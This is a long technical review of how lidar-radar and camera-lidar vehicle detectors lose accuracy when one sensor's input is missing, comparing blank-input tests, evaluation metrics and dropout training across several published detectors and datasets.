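# Vehicle detection when lidar or radar input is missing: what is lost and what sensor fusion can recover

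## Sensors, detectors and how the loss of an input is measured

Vehicle detection means finding the other vehicles on the road and placing a box around each one that gives its position, size and heading. A self-driving car does this with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar, which measures it with radio waves, usually along with cameras. Combining data from several sensors is called fusion, and many current research systems do it inside a single neural network. Fusion generally makes detection more accurate while every sensor works. But a network trained on lidar and radar together depends on both, and one of them can drop out, for example because ice covers its window or the unit stops working in the cold. A missing sensor is one that delivers no data while the detector is running, whatever the cause.

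How far detection falls when an input is lost depends partly on the sensor, since lidar and radar fail in different conditions, and partly on how detection is scored. The same fault can lower a detector's score by four points or fifteen, depending on how closely a predicted box must match the true one.

### What lidar and radar measure

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared light and times their echoes. Each echo gives one point in space, and a spinning unit collects a full circle of points many times a second. The cars used to collect *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), now a standard dataset, carried a 32-beam lidar that turned 20 times a second, reached about 70 m and measured distance to within 2 cm.

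Fog is a well-known problem for lidar because its droplets scatter infrared light. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, give a formula for the loss. The share of light that remains after a distance d is e^(−αd), with α = (0.115λ + 3.84)/V, where λ is the wavelength in micrometres and V the visibility in metres. For a common lidar wavelength of 0.905 micrometres and dense fog with 50 m of visibility, α is about 0.079 per metre, and roughly 2% of the light remains after 50 m. An echo from a car 50 m away has to cross the fog twice, which leaves about 0.04%. Qian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Robust Multimodal Vehicle Detection in Foggy Weather*, simulated fog of almost exactly that density and found that it reduced a 32-beam lidar's range to 15 m. Some of the scattered light also returns to the sensor and produces points where there is no object, so fog can cause false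 detections as well as missed vehicles.

The literature is less settled on rain. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, put the loss in heavy rain at about 10 decibels per kilometre for radar and 35 for lidar. In Srivastav and Mandal's model, radar loses more than lidar, though neither loses much. They think false points from the raindrops are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues also cite tests in which an even layer of dust on a lidar scanner's surface cut its maximum range by 75%.

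Radar waves are about 4 mm long, far larger than a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with almost no loss. Most automotive radars transmit chirps, radio waves of steadily rising frequency. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the object's distance. Comparing the echoes of successive chirps gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes, which an ordinary lidar cannot measure directly. Comparing the echo across a row of antennas gives the object's direction.

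Radar measures direction poorly because a car has room for only a small row of antennas. Srivastav and Mandal list an angular resolution of 4° for an older short-range radar, 1° for a newer one and 0.1° for a spinning lidar. At 50 m those angles span about 3.5 m, 0.9 m and 9 cm, so the older radar cannot reliably separate two side-by-side cars by angle alone. Nearby surfaces also reflect millimetre waves like mirrors, and the bounced echoes appear as objects that do not exist.

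### Three kinds of radar, four datasets

Radars differ widely, and a result for one may not hold for another. The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with 1.4 million labelled boxes. Its radars output a short list of points, each with a range, an angle and a speed but no height. Qian and colleagues count about 200 radar points per frame, against about 35,000 lidar points. The radar points are sparse partly because the radar's software keeps only the echoes that stand out from the background. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) noted in *K-Radar* that the best lidar detector on nuScenes then scored 69.7 on the dataset's main accuracy measure, and the best radar-only detector scored 4.9. If a fusion network loses little accuracy on nuScenes when its radar is missing, the reason may only be that this radar provided little information.

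*The Oxford Radar RobotCar Dataset* (Barnes, Gadd and colleagues, 2019) provides much richer radar data. It covers 280 km of driving in central Oxford, recorded with a rotating radar that turns four times a second and measures echo strength in 400 directions, out to 163 m. This gives a dense overhead picture of the surroundings, without height or speed. The dataset came without vehicle boxes, so Qian and colleagues drew them by hand on the lidar points. This is common practice and probably makes lidar look slightly better than it is. Srivastav and Mandal warn that labels made from lidar or camera data can be inaccurate for radar.

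4D radar measures height as well as range, direction and speed. The K-Radar dataset contains 35,000 frames from South Korea, including fog, rain, sleet and snow, and stores the radar's full output of around 65 million numbers per frame. Paek and colleagues trained two detectors on it, and the one that used height scored 47.4 for sedans, compared with 40.1 for the one that did not. The two networks also had different internal layers, so height may not account for the whole gain. *Multi-class Road User Detection with 3+1D Radar* (Palffy, Pool and colleagues, 2022) presents the other 4D dataset, View-of-Delft, which has 8,693 frames of dense Dutch city traffic. The same detector design scored higher with 64-layer lidar than with radar, though using height and merging several radar scans narrowed the gap.

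### One frame through a detector

For example, MVDNet, the lidar and radar detector of Qian and colleagues, first divides a 64 by 64 m square around the car into 0.2 m cells. The result is a 320 by 320 grid seen from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV). Each lidar cell holds 36 numbers, 35 for whether a point fell into each 10 cm slice of height and one for the brightness of the echo. Each radar cell holds only the echo strength. An average vehicle in the Oxford data, 2.5 by 5.1 m, covers about 13 by 26 cells.

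An encoder, a stack of layers that slide small filters over the grid, then turns each sensor's grid into a feature map. The map keeps the top-down layout, but its cells contain quantities that the network has learned to compute. The network proposes possible vehicle locations from each map and merges the two lists. For every proposal, it cuts matching patches from the lidar and radar maps and fuses them using attention, a mechanism that weights each patch according to the data, so a patch without lidar echoes can count for less. The network also adds patches from up to four earlier frames. The last layers output a score, position, size and angle for each vehicle, and a final step deletes boxes that overlap a better one.

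MVDNet fuses features, which is called middle fusion. Early fusion joins the raw data before any encoder, and late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and then merges the boxes. Authors use these terms differently. Qian and colleagues call their own MVDNet "late", while Srivastav and Mandal use "early" for any network that learns from several sensors jointly.

The effect of losing a sensor depends heavily on the stage at which the data are fused. With late fusion, the remaining detector still runs as it was trained to, although the merging step may have learned to give its output less weight. Srivastav and Mandal describe a related problem in bad weather, where the merging step may continue to discount the radar's estimate of a vehicle's shape even when lidar has become the worse source. With early or middle fusion, every layer after the join needs input from both sensors, so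 testers usually replace the missing data with zeros. In a lidar grid like MVDNet's, a zero means that no point fell in that cell. With this substitution, a failed lidar gives the network the same input as an empty landscape, and the network can tell the two apart only from the radar data unless it also receives a signal that the lidar has failed.

### How a tester counts a hit

The usual test of a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Three-dimensional scores use volumes in place of areas. Suppose a detector gets everything about a vehicle right except that its box, 2.5 m wide, lies a distance d too far to one side. The length cancels out, and

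IoU = (2.5 − d) / (2.5 + d).

If a predicted box matches the size and heading of a true box 2.5 m wide and 5.1 m long but is shifted sideways by d metres, their intersection over union (IoU) is (2.5 − d)/(2.5 + d). The IoU is 0.8 at d = 0.28 m and 0.5 at d = 0.83 m. For a shift along the vehicle, 5.1 replaces 2.5 in the formula.

| IoU threshold | Largest sideways shift | Largest lengthwise shift |
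|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 m | 0.57 m |
| 0.65 | 0.53 m | 1.08 m |
| 0.5 | 0.83 m | 1.70 m |
| 0.3 | 1.35 m | 2.75 m |

Qian and colleagues report results at the three stricter thresholds. Paek and colleagues count a detection as correct from a threshold of 0.3, so a box more than a metre off to the side can still pass. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable. Losing lidar will also cause errors that count against a detector at 0.8 but not at 0.3, because lidar supplies most of the precision in position.

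Average precision (AP) is calculated from this count. A detector assigns a confidence score to each box. If it reports only its most confident boxes, most of them are correct (high precision) but it misses many vehicles (low recall). As it reports more boxes, recall rises and precision tends to fall. AP summarises precision over all levels of recall in one number from 0 to 100, and mAP is the mean AP over object classes such as cars, pedestrians and bicycles.

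nuScenes departs from IoU. Caesar and colleagues point out that a narrow object needs only a small error in position for its IoU to reach zero: a pedestrian box 0.6 m wide, placed 0.6 m to the side, no longer overlaps the true one. They count a hit when the centres of the two boxes lie within a set distance on the ground, and they average AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Their second measure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), adds the quality of the boxes that did match:

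NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over five errors] / 10,

with mAP as a fraction. The errors concern position, size, heading, speed and attributes, an attribute being something like whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

In the original paper, the lidar detector PointPillars and the camera-only detector MonoDIS had nearly the same mAP, 30.5 and 30.4, but PointPillars reached an NDS of 45.3 and MonoDIS only 38.4. Much of the gap came from speed estimates. MonoDIS was off by 1.55 m/s on average, and since any error above 1 counts as 1, it earned nothing on that term. If a network loses a sensor and its mAP falls by 20 points while the remaining boxes stay as accurate as before, NDS falls by only 10, so NDS alone can understate the loss of detected vehicles. Both measures are still standard and are used, for example, in *CrossRay3D* (2025), a detector for lidar and cameras.

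### Kinds of loss

The simplest case is total loss, when one sensor delivers no data. The fair comparison is a single-sensor baseline, a detector trained from the start on only the remaining sensor. If a fusion network without its radar input scores below a lidar-only detector, it is also failing to make full use of the lidar data it still receives.

A sensor can also lose part of its field of view. Paek and colleagues saw sleet freeze onto the front of their lidar and block its view of the vehicles ahead. A lidar in that state still delivers points from other directions. *BEVFusion* (2022), a detector for lidar and cameras, simulates this fault by keeping only the lidar points within 60° or 90° on either side of a central direction. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) uses the same two ranges and adds a range of zero, which is total loss. *Reliability-Driven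 LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) follows the same scheme. *PoIFusion* (2024) discards a sector of the lidar points and simulates a failed camera by filling its image with zeros.

Lidar can miss a single object while capturing the rest of the scene normally, for example when a wet car reflects too little light. BEVFusion simulates this by giving each frame a 50% chance of being affected and each object in an affected frame a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points, so on average a quarter of the objects disappear from the lidar data. This fault is harder for a car's self-checks to detect than a complete lidar failure because the sensor otherwise appears to work normally.

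Thinning leaves fewer points in every part of the scene. Caesar and colleagues measured something similar when they gave PointPillars one turn of the lidar instead of the last ten. mAP fell from 28.8 to 21.9 and NDS from 44.8 to 31.8, while the average speed error rose from 0.30 to 1.21 m/s. The increase in speed error has little to do with density, because a single turn contains almost no information about motion.

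Data can also arrive complete but late, or out of step with the other sensor. The Oxford radar takes 0.25 seconds per turn and the lidar 0.05 seconds. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 2.5 m during one radar turn. A threshold of 0.8 allows an error of 0.57 m along the car's length, which the car covers in 57 milliseconds. Qian and colleagues corrected for the mismatch before training. When they repeated the experiment without the correction, AP fell from 89.2 to 85.1 at a threshold of 0.5, and from 71.8 to 56.7 at 0.8.

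## Tests that switch off a sensor in a finished detector

The most direct way to measure the effect of losing a sensor is to take a detector trained on all its sensors and, without retraining it, replace one sensor's input with zeros. The boxes it still outputs show how much it can do with the remaining input. For lidar and radar, the most useful case is MVDNet, the 2021 detector of Qian and colleagues, which loses a good deal of accuracy in this kind of test but keeps working. Several camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes stop working almost entirely without lidar input, and most of the difference seems to come from how the detectors combine their sensors.

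### MVDNet and its single-sensor versions

MVDNet first proposes vehicle locations from each sensor's map, then fuses the matching lidar and radar patches. To propose locations, it places preset boxes, 3.68 by 7.35 m and at four angles, over each map and scores how likely each box is to contain a vehicle. Because it searches the two maps separately, it can still propose a vehicle that only the radar picks up.

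The second stage relies on attention. In outline, the calculation for the radar patch is

r′ = softmax[(W₁l)(W₂l)ᵀ] · W₃r + r

where r and l are the radar and lidar features of the patch, the W's are matrices that the network learns, and softmax turns numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The lidar features alone set the weights, and the weights determine how the parts of the radar feature mix. The "+ r" at the end adds the original radar features back unchanged. The lidar patch goes through the same calculation with the roles exchanged, and the network then joins the two results.

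Qian and colleagues also built lidar-only and radar-only baselines for MVDNet by removing the other sensor's branch from both stages. They average the baselines' scores over clear and foggy tests in the main paper and report them separately by weather in the *Supplementary Material*. The fog is simulated and affects only the lidar.

| Version of MVDNet | Test weather | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.65 | AP at IoU 0.8 |
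|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | Clear | 90.9 | 88.8 | 74.6 |
| Lidar only | Clear | 87.0 | 85.8 | 72.5 |
| Lidar and radar | Fog | 87.4 | 84.6 | 68.9 |
| Lidar only | Fog | 77.6 | 75.7 | 63.2 |
| Radar only | Either | 73.0 | 68.3 | 43.3 |

In clear weather, adding radar raises lidar's score by only 2 to 4 points. Qian and colleagues attribute the gain to radar sometimes detecting vehicles behind bushes and walls. In fog, the gain is 6 to 10 points. Lidar alone still beats radar alone on average in fog, but the average includes light fog as well as dense. In the densest fog they tested, three other lidar-only detectors scored below 50, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, while MVDNet stayed near 75. Radar alone would probably beat lidar alone in fog that dense.

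The strict threshold lowers the radar-only version's AP most, from 73.0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 43.3 at 0.8, while the lidar-only version falls from 87.0 to 72.5. The radar finds most of the vehicles but places many of them too imprecisely, and its coarse angular resolution explains much of this. The Oxford radar measures in steps of 0.9° and the lidar in steps of 0.33°, which are 50 cm and 18 cm wide at a distance of 32 m. A box can be off sideways by at most 28 cm at a threshold of 0.8 and 83 cm at 0.5. One radar step is therefore wider than the strict limit for any car more than about 18 m away, but it stays within the loose limit everywhere in the scored area. This is only a rough guide, since the network can combine neighbouring directions and several frames.

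Two features of the scoring favour the radar. The scoring evaluates MVDNet's boxes in bird's-eye view, so the radar's inability to measure height doesn't lower the score. It also counts only vehicles within 32 m ahead, behind or to either side, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 2.3 seconds. Beyond that range, the radar's steps are even wider.

### MVDNet with blank inputs

In *Modality-Agnostic Learning for Radar-Lidar Fusion in Vehicle Detection* (2022), Li, Park and colleagues ran detectors on the same Oxford frames with either the radar map or the whole lidar grid set to zero. They were developing a training method to handle a missing sensor, starting from MVDNet. They report that MVDNet scores 90.9 at an IoU of 0.5 and 74.6 at 0.8 with both sensors, 82.3 and 67.8 without radar, and 73.4 and 43.3 without lidar.

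These last four figures match the scores of Qian and colleagues' separately trained versions almost digit for digit, so they are probably not blank-input results. Averaged over clear and foggy tests, the lidar-only version scored 82.28 and 67.83, and the radar-only version 73.04 and 43.25. The scores at 0.65 match too. A fusion network with half its input blank is very unlikely to produce the same numbers at every threshold for both sensors, so Li and colleagues most likely reused the published baselines. The comparison also mixes weather conditions, because 90.9 comes from clear frames and 82.3 from an average that includes fog. In clear weather the lidar-only version scores 87.0, which reduces the gap from 8.6 points to 3.9.

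Other rows in the same paper look like genuine blank-input tests. One is for MVDNet trained only on clear lidar, and its scores match none of the published baselines. Another is for a variant with the same architecture, trained on clear and fogged lidar with a running average of its own weights as a guide. Neither detector was trained on blank inputs.

| Detector | Input at test time | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.65 | AP at IoU 0.8 |
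|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDNet, clear training | Both sensors | 87.2 | 86.1 | 72.6 |
| MVDNet, clear training | Blank radar | 80.5 | 77.1 | 64.8 |
| MVDNet, clear training | Blank lidar | 71.0 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Variant, clear and fog training | Both sensors | 94.5 | 93.7 | 80.2 |
| Variant, clear and fog training | Blank radar | 85.7 | 83.5 | 70.4 |
| Variant, clear and fog training | Blank lidar | 75.1 | 72.5 | 51.6 |

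Switching off the radar lowers these detectors' scores by 7 to 10 points. Switching off the lidar lowers them by 16 to 21 points at the two looser thresholds and by 29 to 33 at the strictest. Another variant, which differs from plain MVDNet only in the weight averaging, gives similar results. Without radar it scores 82.7 at the loosest threshold and 68.7 at the strictest, and without lidar it scores 73.4 and 48.8.

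With one sensor blank, the variant in the table still performs about as well as a detector built for the remaining sensor. Without lidar, it scores above the radar-only baseline of Qian and colleagues, at 75.1 against 73.0 for the loosest threshold and 51.6 against 43.3 for the strictest. Without radar, it scores one to two points below the lidar-only baseline in clear weather. The comparison somewhat favors the variant, because it is a stronger detector than MVDNet to begin with, and single-sensor versions trained in the same way would probably also score higher than these baselines.

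### Camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes

Detectors did much worse in similar tests on nuScenes. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* covers three fusion detectors, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion, and the lidar-only CenterPoint. The tests kept the cameras working but limited the lidar's view to a sector and then removed it entirely.

| Detector | Full lidar (mAP) | 180° sector | 120° sector | No lidar |
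|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.8 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 0 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 29.3 | 20.3 | 0 |

Without lidar, the three fusion detectors found nothing, although six cameras still covered the full circle. The same happened on Waymo, another large driving dataset. When the lidar covers only a 120° sector, every detector in the table keeps between 27% and 30% of its score, with or without cameras, so the cameras add almost nothing outside that sector. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scores 34.9 on the same data. All three fusion networks would have done worse than that after losing half of their lidar view.

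The benchmark also deleted the lidar points of individual objects with a probability of one half. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6 and PointAugmenting's from 46.9 to 21.3, about as much as a detector using only lidar would lose.

Losing cameras can also sharply reduce accuracy. When all cameras except the front one were lost, TransFusion's mAP fell only from 66.9 to 64.4, but MVX-Net's fell from 61.0 to 17.5, far below the 56.8 that CenterPoint reaches without any camera. Most fusion networks in these tests rely mainly on lidar, but MVX-Net depends heavily on both sensors, and losing either one is enough to make it fail.

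Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, ran a comparable test under the name RoboBEV. When lidar was lost completely, every model's NDS dropped to zero. To get usable numbers, they kept the points in a 90° sector in front of the car. mAP still fell by 89% for BEVFusion, from 68.5 to 7.9, and by 95% for TransFusion, from 64.5 to 3.4. Two research groups gave their detectors the name BEVFusion, and the one tested here is a different network from the one in the previous section. Its camera-only version reaches an mAP of 35.6, far higher than the fusion network reached with intact camera input and a quarter of its lidar view.

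Most of this doesn't show in NDS. BEVFusion's NDS fell from 71.4 to 33.4 with the sensor off. Only about 4 of the remaining 33.4 points come from mAP, and more than 29 come from the accuracy of the few boxes that did match. TransFusion ended with a slightly higher NDS, 34.7, although its mAP was less than half of BEVFusion's.

The exact size of TransFusion's drop is uncertain. A detector that worked normally inside a 90° sector and found nothing outside it would keep about a quarter of its score, or 16 points. RoboBEV reports 3.4 points at 90°. The 2022 benchmark reports 20.3 at 120°, and the extra 30° cannot easily explain the difference. The two teams may have pointed the sector in different directions or used different versions of the model. In both results, TransFusion scores far below what cameras alone can achieve.

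Blanking the camera input reduced accuracy much less in RoboBEV. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 62.5 and TransFusion's from 64.5 to 57.6. BEVFusion's lidar-only version scores 64.7, about two points higher than the fusion version with blank camera input.

### Thinning the lidar instead of removing it

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (November 2025), Kumar, Brophy and colleagues tested the BEVFusion detector from the RoboBEV study, removing lidar data in smaller steps. They deleted points at random across the whole scene, left the cameras clean and did not retrain the detector.

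| Lidar points removed | 0% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-only version (mAP) | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
| Lidar and cameras (mAP) | 68.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 59.1 | 50.1 |

Adding cameras raises the score by about 4 points when the lidar is intact and by 16 when 90% of the lidar points are removed. With the lidar thinned that much, the fusion network scores 50.1, compared with 35.6 for the camera-only version and 34.1 for the lidar-only version.

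The same network reached an mAP of 50.1 with 10% of the lidar points spread over the whole scene, but only 7.9 in RoboBEV's test, which kept every point within a 90° sector. The difference seems to depend on whether each vehicle still has some lidar points on it. Random thinning leaves a few points on many vehicles, which is enough for the network to use the camera features at the same place, whereas vehicles outside the 90° sector have none. Kumar and colleagues removed at most 90% of the points, so they did not measure what happens when the last points disappear, which is probably where mAP falls most steeply.

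### Why an unprepared detector collapses

In some networks, vehicle detection starts from the lidar. TransFusion first detects objects in the lidar data and then refines those detections with camera images, so a clear image of a car does not help if no lidar proposal directs the network to that part of the image. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, note that this order makes it impossible to run the detector without lidar. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* gives the same explanation for the large losses it reports when the lidar's field of view shrinks.

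PointAugmenting and MVX-Net have a related weakness. They attach image features to individual lidar points, so they cannot use the image features when there are no points. The early fusion network in *Radar Voxel Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Nobis, Shafiei and colleagues, 2021) also colours each lidar point with the matching camera pixel, so it would lose the camera data if the lidar failed. It would keep the radar data, because radar points enter the network as points of their own. Nobis and colleagues trained versions with different inputs instead of switching sensors off in a finished network, and found that adding radar raised AP by about 5.1% over lidar alone. That gain shows how much a sensor helps a network trained with it, and it can be much smaller than the loss when the sensor drops out of a network that depends on it.

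BEVFusion builds a top-down map from each sensor instead of starting from lidar proposals. It stacks the two maps (concatenation) and passes the stack through convolution layers. Losing lidar causes trouble because those layers were trained with both sensors. As a made-up example, suppose one unit in the first of these layers computes c + 2l − 4 from a camera feature c and a lidar feature l, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a car, with c = 1 and l = 3, the output is 3. For empty road, both features are 0, so the sum is −4 and the output is 0. If the lidar is blanked, the car gives 1 − 4 = −3, and the output is 0, the same as for empty road. The camera feature for the car is still 1, but that is too small to pass a threshold learned with both sensors. A camera-only network could have learned 4c − 1 instead, which gives 3 for the car.

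A blank lidar grid also looks the same as an empty landscape. Nearly all the empty lidar cells in the training data are places with nothing in them, so the network probably learns to treat an empty cell as evidence that nothing is there. A full set of black camera images, by contrast, hardly ever occurs in the training data. This explanation is an inference, not a measured effect, but it fits the difference between thinned lidar and lidar missing from a whole sector.

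Concatenation, often blamed for these losses, does only slightly worse than averaging when training includes blank inputs. *UniBEV* (2023), a camera and lidar detector designed for missing sensors, avoids concatenation on the ground that the missing sensor's channels fill with zeros and the other sensor cannot make up for them. With blank inputs in training, concatenation reaches a mAP of 51.9, summarised over the different sensor combinations, against 52.3 for simple averaging of the two maps and 52.5 for a weighted average. Leaving blank inputs out of training lowers accuracy far more. A version of *UniBEV* that never trained on camera-only input reached 3.0 mAP from cameras alone, although lidar-only detection needed no such training. Xie and colleagues suggest that lidar features may dominate during training, which would leave the camera branch little need to learn to locate objects by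 itself. By contrast, *MambaFusion* (2026), a camera and lidar detector that did train with sensors missing, keeps 67.3% of its mAP without lidar.

Some designs mix the sensors even before the join. Paek and Kong describe two such networks for lidar and 4D radar. 3D-LRF applies attention between lidar and radar features and then concatenates them, while L4DR weights each sensor's map using a combination of both. If the lidar fails in such a network, the radar features that reach the detector change too, even though the radar still works. *ESAFusion* (2026) raises the same problem for single grid cells. Lidar and radar often register the same vehicle in slightly different cells, so a network that combines only data from the same cell leaves those radar returns without lidar support even when both sensors work.

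*Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) tests detectors that fuse camera and 4D radar with the camera switched off. Its own detector stays accurate on radar alone, while an older fusion network, SGDet3D, does badly. The paper attributes SGDet3D's poor result to its complex fusion design. This agrees with Paek and Kong's explanation, but the networks differ in more than their fusion, so the test does not isolate its effect.

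MVDNet avoids several of these problems. Its radar branch makes its own proposals. In the attention formula, a blank lidar grid gives nearly the same l for every proposal, so the weights carry no information about the scene, but the "+ r" term still passes the radar features through. Qian and colleagues traced which inputs affected the fused features of a vehicle beyond the range of the fogged lidar, and found that only the radar contributed. Radar also has an advantage over the cameras that remained in the nuScenes tests, because it measures position directly.

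Training on fogged lidar teaches the network that vehicles can exist where the lidar returns nothing, but this explains only a small part of the detector's accuracy when its lidar is blank. In that test, the variant trained on clear and fogged frames scored 75.1 at an IoU of 0.5, and the same variant trained only on clear frames scored 74.5.

### What a blank array leaves out

A blank array is a simple fault because all the data vanish at once and nothing false replaces them. Many real faults are more complicated. The 2022 benchmark also replaced the lidar data in half of all frames with data from earlier frames, as if the stream had frozen. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 33.4 and CenterPoint's from 56.8 to 26.1. A frozen lidar still delivers a full set of points that looks normal, but the vehicles have moved since those points were recorded.

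Degraded sensor data can lower accuracy as much as missing data. In RoboBEV, BEVFusion's NDS was 67.9 with darkened camera images and 68.0 with black ones, compared with 69.3 for the lidar-only version. Simulated dirt on the lens did less harm in the study by Kumar and colleagues, lowering the fused mAP only from 68.5 to 65.7. Their lidar test is limited because it removes points evenly at every distance, whereas fog removes distant points first and adds false points nearby.

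Tests with blank inputs also don't show whether the car would notice the fault. A lidar that stops sending any data is easy to detect, and the software could then switch to a separate detector trained on the remaining sensors. In that case the single-sensor baseline is the relevant score, and the blank-input score is too pessimistic. Li and colleagues warn, however, that training a separate model for every combination of sensors may require too many resources. If the car does not notice the fault, the fusion network keeps using bad data, and a test with clean zeros may be too optimistic.

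Many studies also leave out the single-sensor baseline. RoboBEV has camera-only and lidar-only scores for BEVFusion but none for TransFusion. The 67.3% for *MambaFusion* is a share of its own full score, so it does not show whether a camera-only detector would have done better. A sensible minimum, proposed in the 2022 benchmark, is that a fusion network that loses one sensor should do no worse than a detector built for the other. BEVFusion falls short of this by about 2 points of mAP when its cameras go blank, and by about 28 when it keeps only a quarter of its lidar view.

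## Training experiments that prepare a detector for a missing sensor

Most of the collapses described above happened because nobody had trained those detectors on a blank sensor. The obvious remedy is dropout training, which removes one sensor's data from some training frames but keeps the labels the same, so the network has to learn to find the same vehicles from the remaining data.

Training a detector for a missing sensor works well when the radar or the cameras drop out. Most of the detectors below then score within about a point of a lidar-only detector. Losing the lidar is harder to make up for. On nuScenes, the results range from 16 points below a camera-only detector to 2 points above it. Researchers have run far fewer experiments on lidar-radar fusion, and the best result there lacks the comparison needed to explain it.

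### The dropout rule in CramNet

*CramNet* (Hwang, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2022) describes a dropout rule for training a detector that fuses a camera with a rotating radar. Each time a training frame comes up, the program has a 20% chance of replacing one sensor's features with zeros, and it picks the camera or the radar with equal probability. The network therefore trains on both sensors in 80% of frames, on the camera alone in 10% and on the radar alone in 10%.

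The rule changes what the training optimises. An ordinary fusion network learns to minimise its error on complete frames, and nothing penalises it for finding no vehicles when one sensor is gone. With dropout, it minimises

0.8 × error(both) + 0.1 × error(camera only) + 0.1 × error(radar only).

The last two terms are small but not zero, so a network that fails completely on one sensor now pays for it.

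CramNet turns camera pixels and radar cells into points in a shared 3D space, and each point carries features the network computed. Hwang and colleagues tried zeroing out data at several stages and found that the choice of stage affected the score with both sensors working.

| What the training removes | AP at IoU 0.5, both sensors present |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.2 |
| Random feature values from either sensor | 57.0 |
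| The whole input of one sensor | 55.8 |
| All 3D points of one sensor | 58.6 |
| The features of one sensor's points, with the positions kept | 61.2 |

Removing the input itself during training gave slightly worse results than removing nothing. Removing the features late, just before fusion, worked best. The researchers attribute this to the earlier layers still training on real images and radar data in every frame.

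Dropout appears to add 5 points here even though no sensor is missing, but I would not rely on that figure. The paper lists the same score, 56.19, for the fusion network without dropout and for the radar-only detector. An exact tie is unlikely, so one score may be a copying error. A second comparison, using a version where radar also corrects the camera's depth estimates, looks more reliable. In that version, dropout raised AP from 60.2 to 62.1.

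That depth correction leaves the camera's depth estimate nearly unchanged when the radar is useless. For each camera pixel, the network averages three distances (its own estimate d, a point 10% closer and a point 10% farther), with weights that depend on how well the radar features match. If the radar features are pure noise, the weights come out about equal, and the average of 0.9d, d and 1.1d is d.

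Hwang and colleagues tested CramNet with noise added to the camera images, but not with a whole sensor missing. The network trained with dropout stayed 2 to 10 points ahead of the one trained without it. Their weather results suggest that this protection is limited. The test car's cameras had no wipers, and in snow the fusion network scored 8.9 while the radar-only version scored 15.8. Training with zeros prepares a network for a sensor that delivers no data, but a snowy image still contains plenty of data, much of it misleading.

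### How much a sensor helps, and how much a network depends on it

Mohta, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models*, tested how dropout training affects a detector that loses its radar input. Their network, developed at Uber's self-driving division, detects road users and predicts where they will be three seconds later. It uses lidar, radar and a front camera, and the team trained it on more than 3 million frames of dense city traffic.

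They zeroed the camera features in 20% of frames and, independently, the radar features in 20%. In 10% of frames they also replaced the brightness of the lidar echoes with its average. This left about 58% of frames complete. They always kept the lidar points, because the network needs the points' positions to place the camera features on its top-down grid.

| Version | Radar at test time | Vehicle AP at IoU 0.7 | Position error after 3 s |
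|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with all sensors | Present | 85.8 | 36.0 cm |
| Trained without radar | Absent | 85.8 | 37.3 cm |
| Trained with all sensors | Removed | 81.2 | 41.3 cm |
| Trained with dropout | Present | 85.9 | 36.8 cm |
| Trained with dropout | Removed | 85.3 | 37.7 cm |

A network that never had radar detects vehicles exactly as well as one that has it, so this radar adds nothing to detection beyond what the lidar and camera provide, although it helps a little in predicting motion. The ordinary fusion network still loses 4.6 points when the radar is missing, entirely because it depends on the radar. Dropout removes nearly all of that loss without lowering the score when all sensors are present.

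The same thing happened with other inputs. Without lidar brightness, the ordinary network's AP for cyclists fell from 72.9 to 63.7. The dropout network scored 72.2 without brightness, slightly better than the 71.6 of a network trained without it.

Mohta and colleagues also varied how often they dropped the camera input in training. More dropout raised the score without the camera but lowered the score with it, so they chose 20% as a compromise. Like the CramNet team, they got better results from zeroing the camera's final features than from blanking the image. A black image still passes through the image network and produces some pattern of numbers, which zeroing the features avoids. In a car, the software would have to detect that the camera has failed before it could insert the zeros.

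### Blank inputs in MVDNet's training

Li and colleagues ran the main experiments on lidar and radar. They started with the simplest approach, adding frames with either the lidar or the radar input blank to MVDNet's training data and keeping the human labels as the target.

With both sensors working in clear weather, AP at an IoU of 0.8 fell from 74.6 to 71.7. The loss was about as large at the looser thresholds and in simulated fog. Some of it may come from a shorter frame history rather than the blank inputs. MVDNet's published scores use four earlier frames, but Li and colleagues had only enough graphics memory for two in their own model and may have used two here as well.

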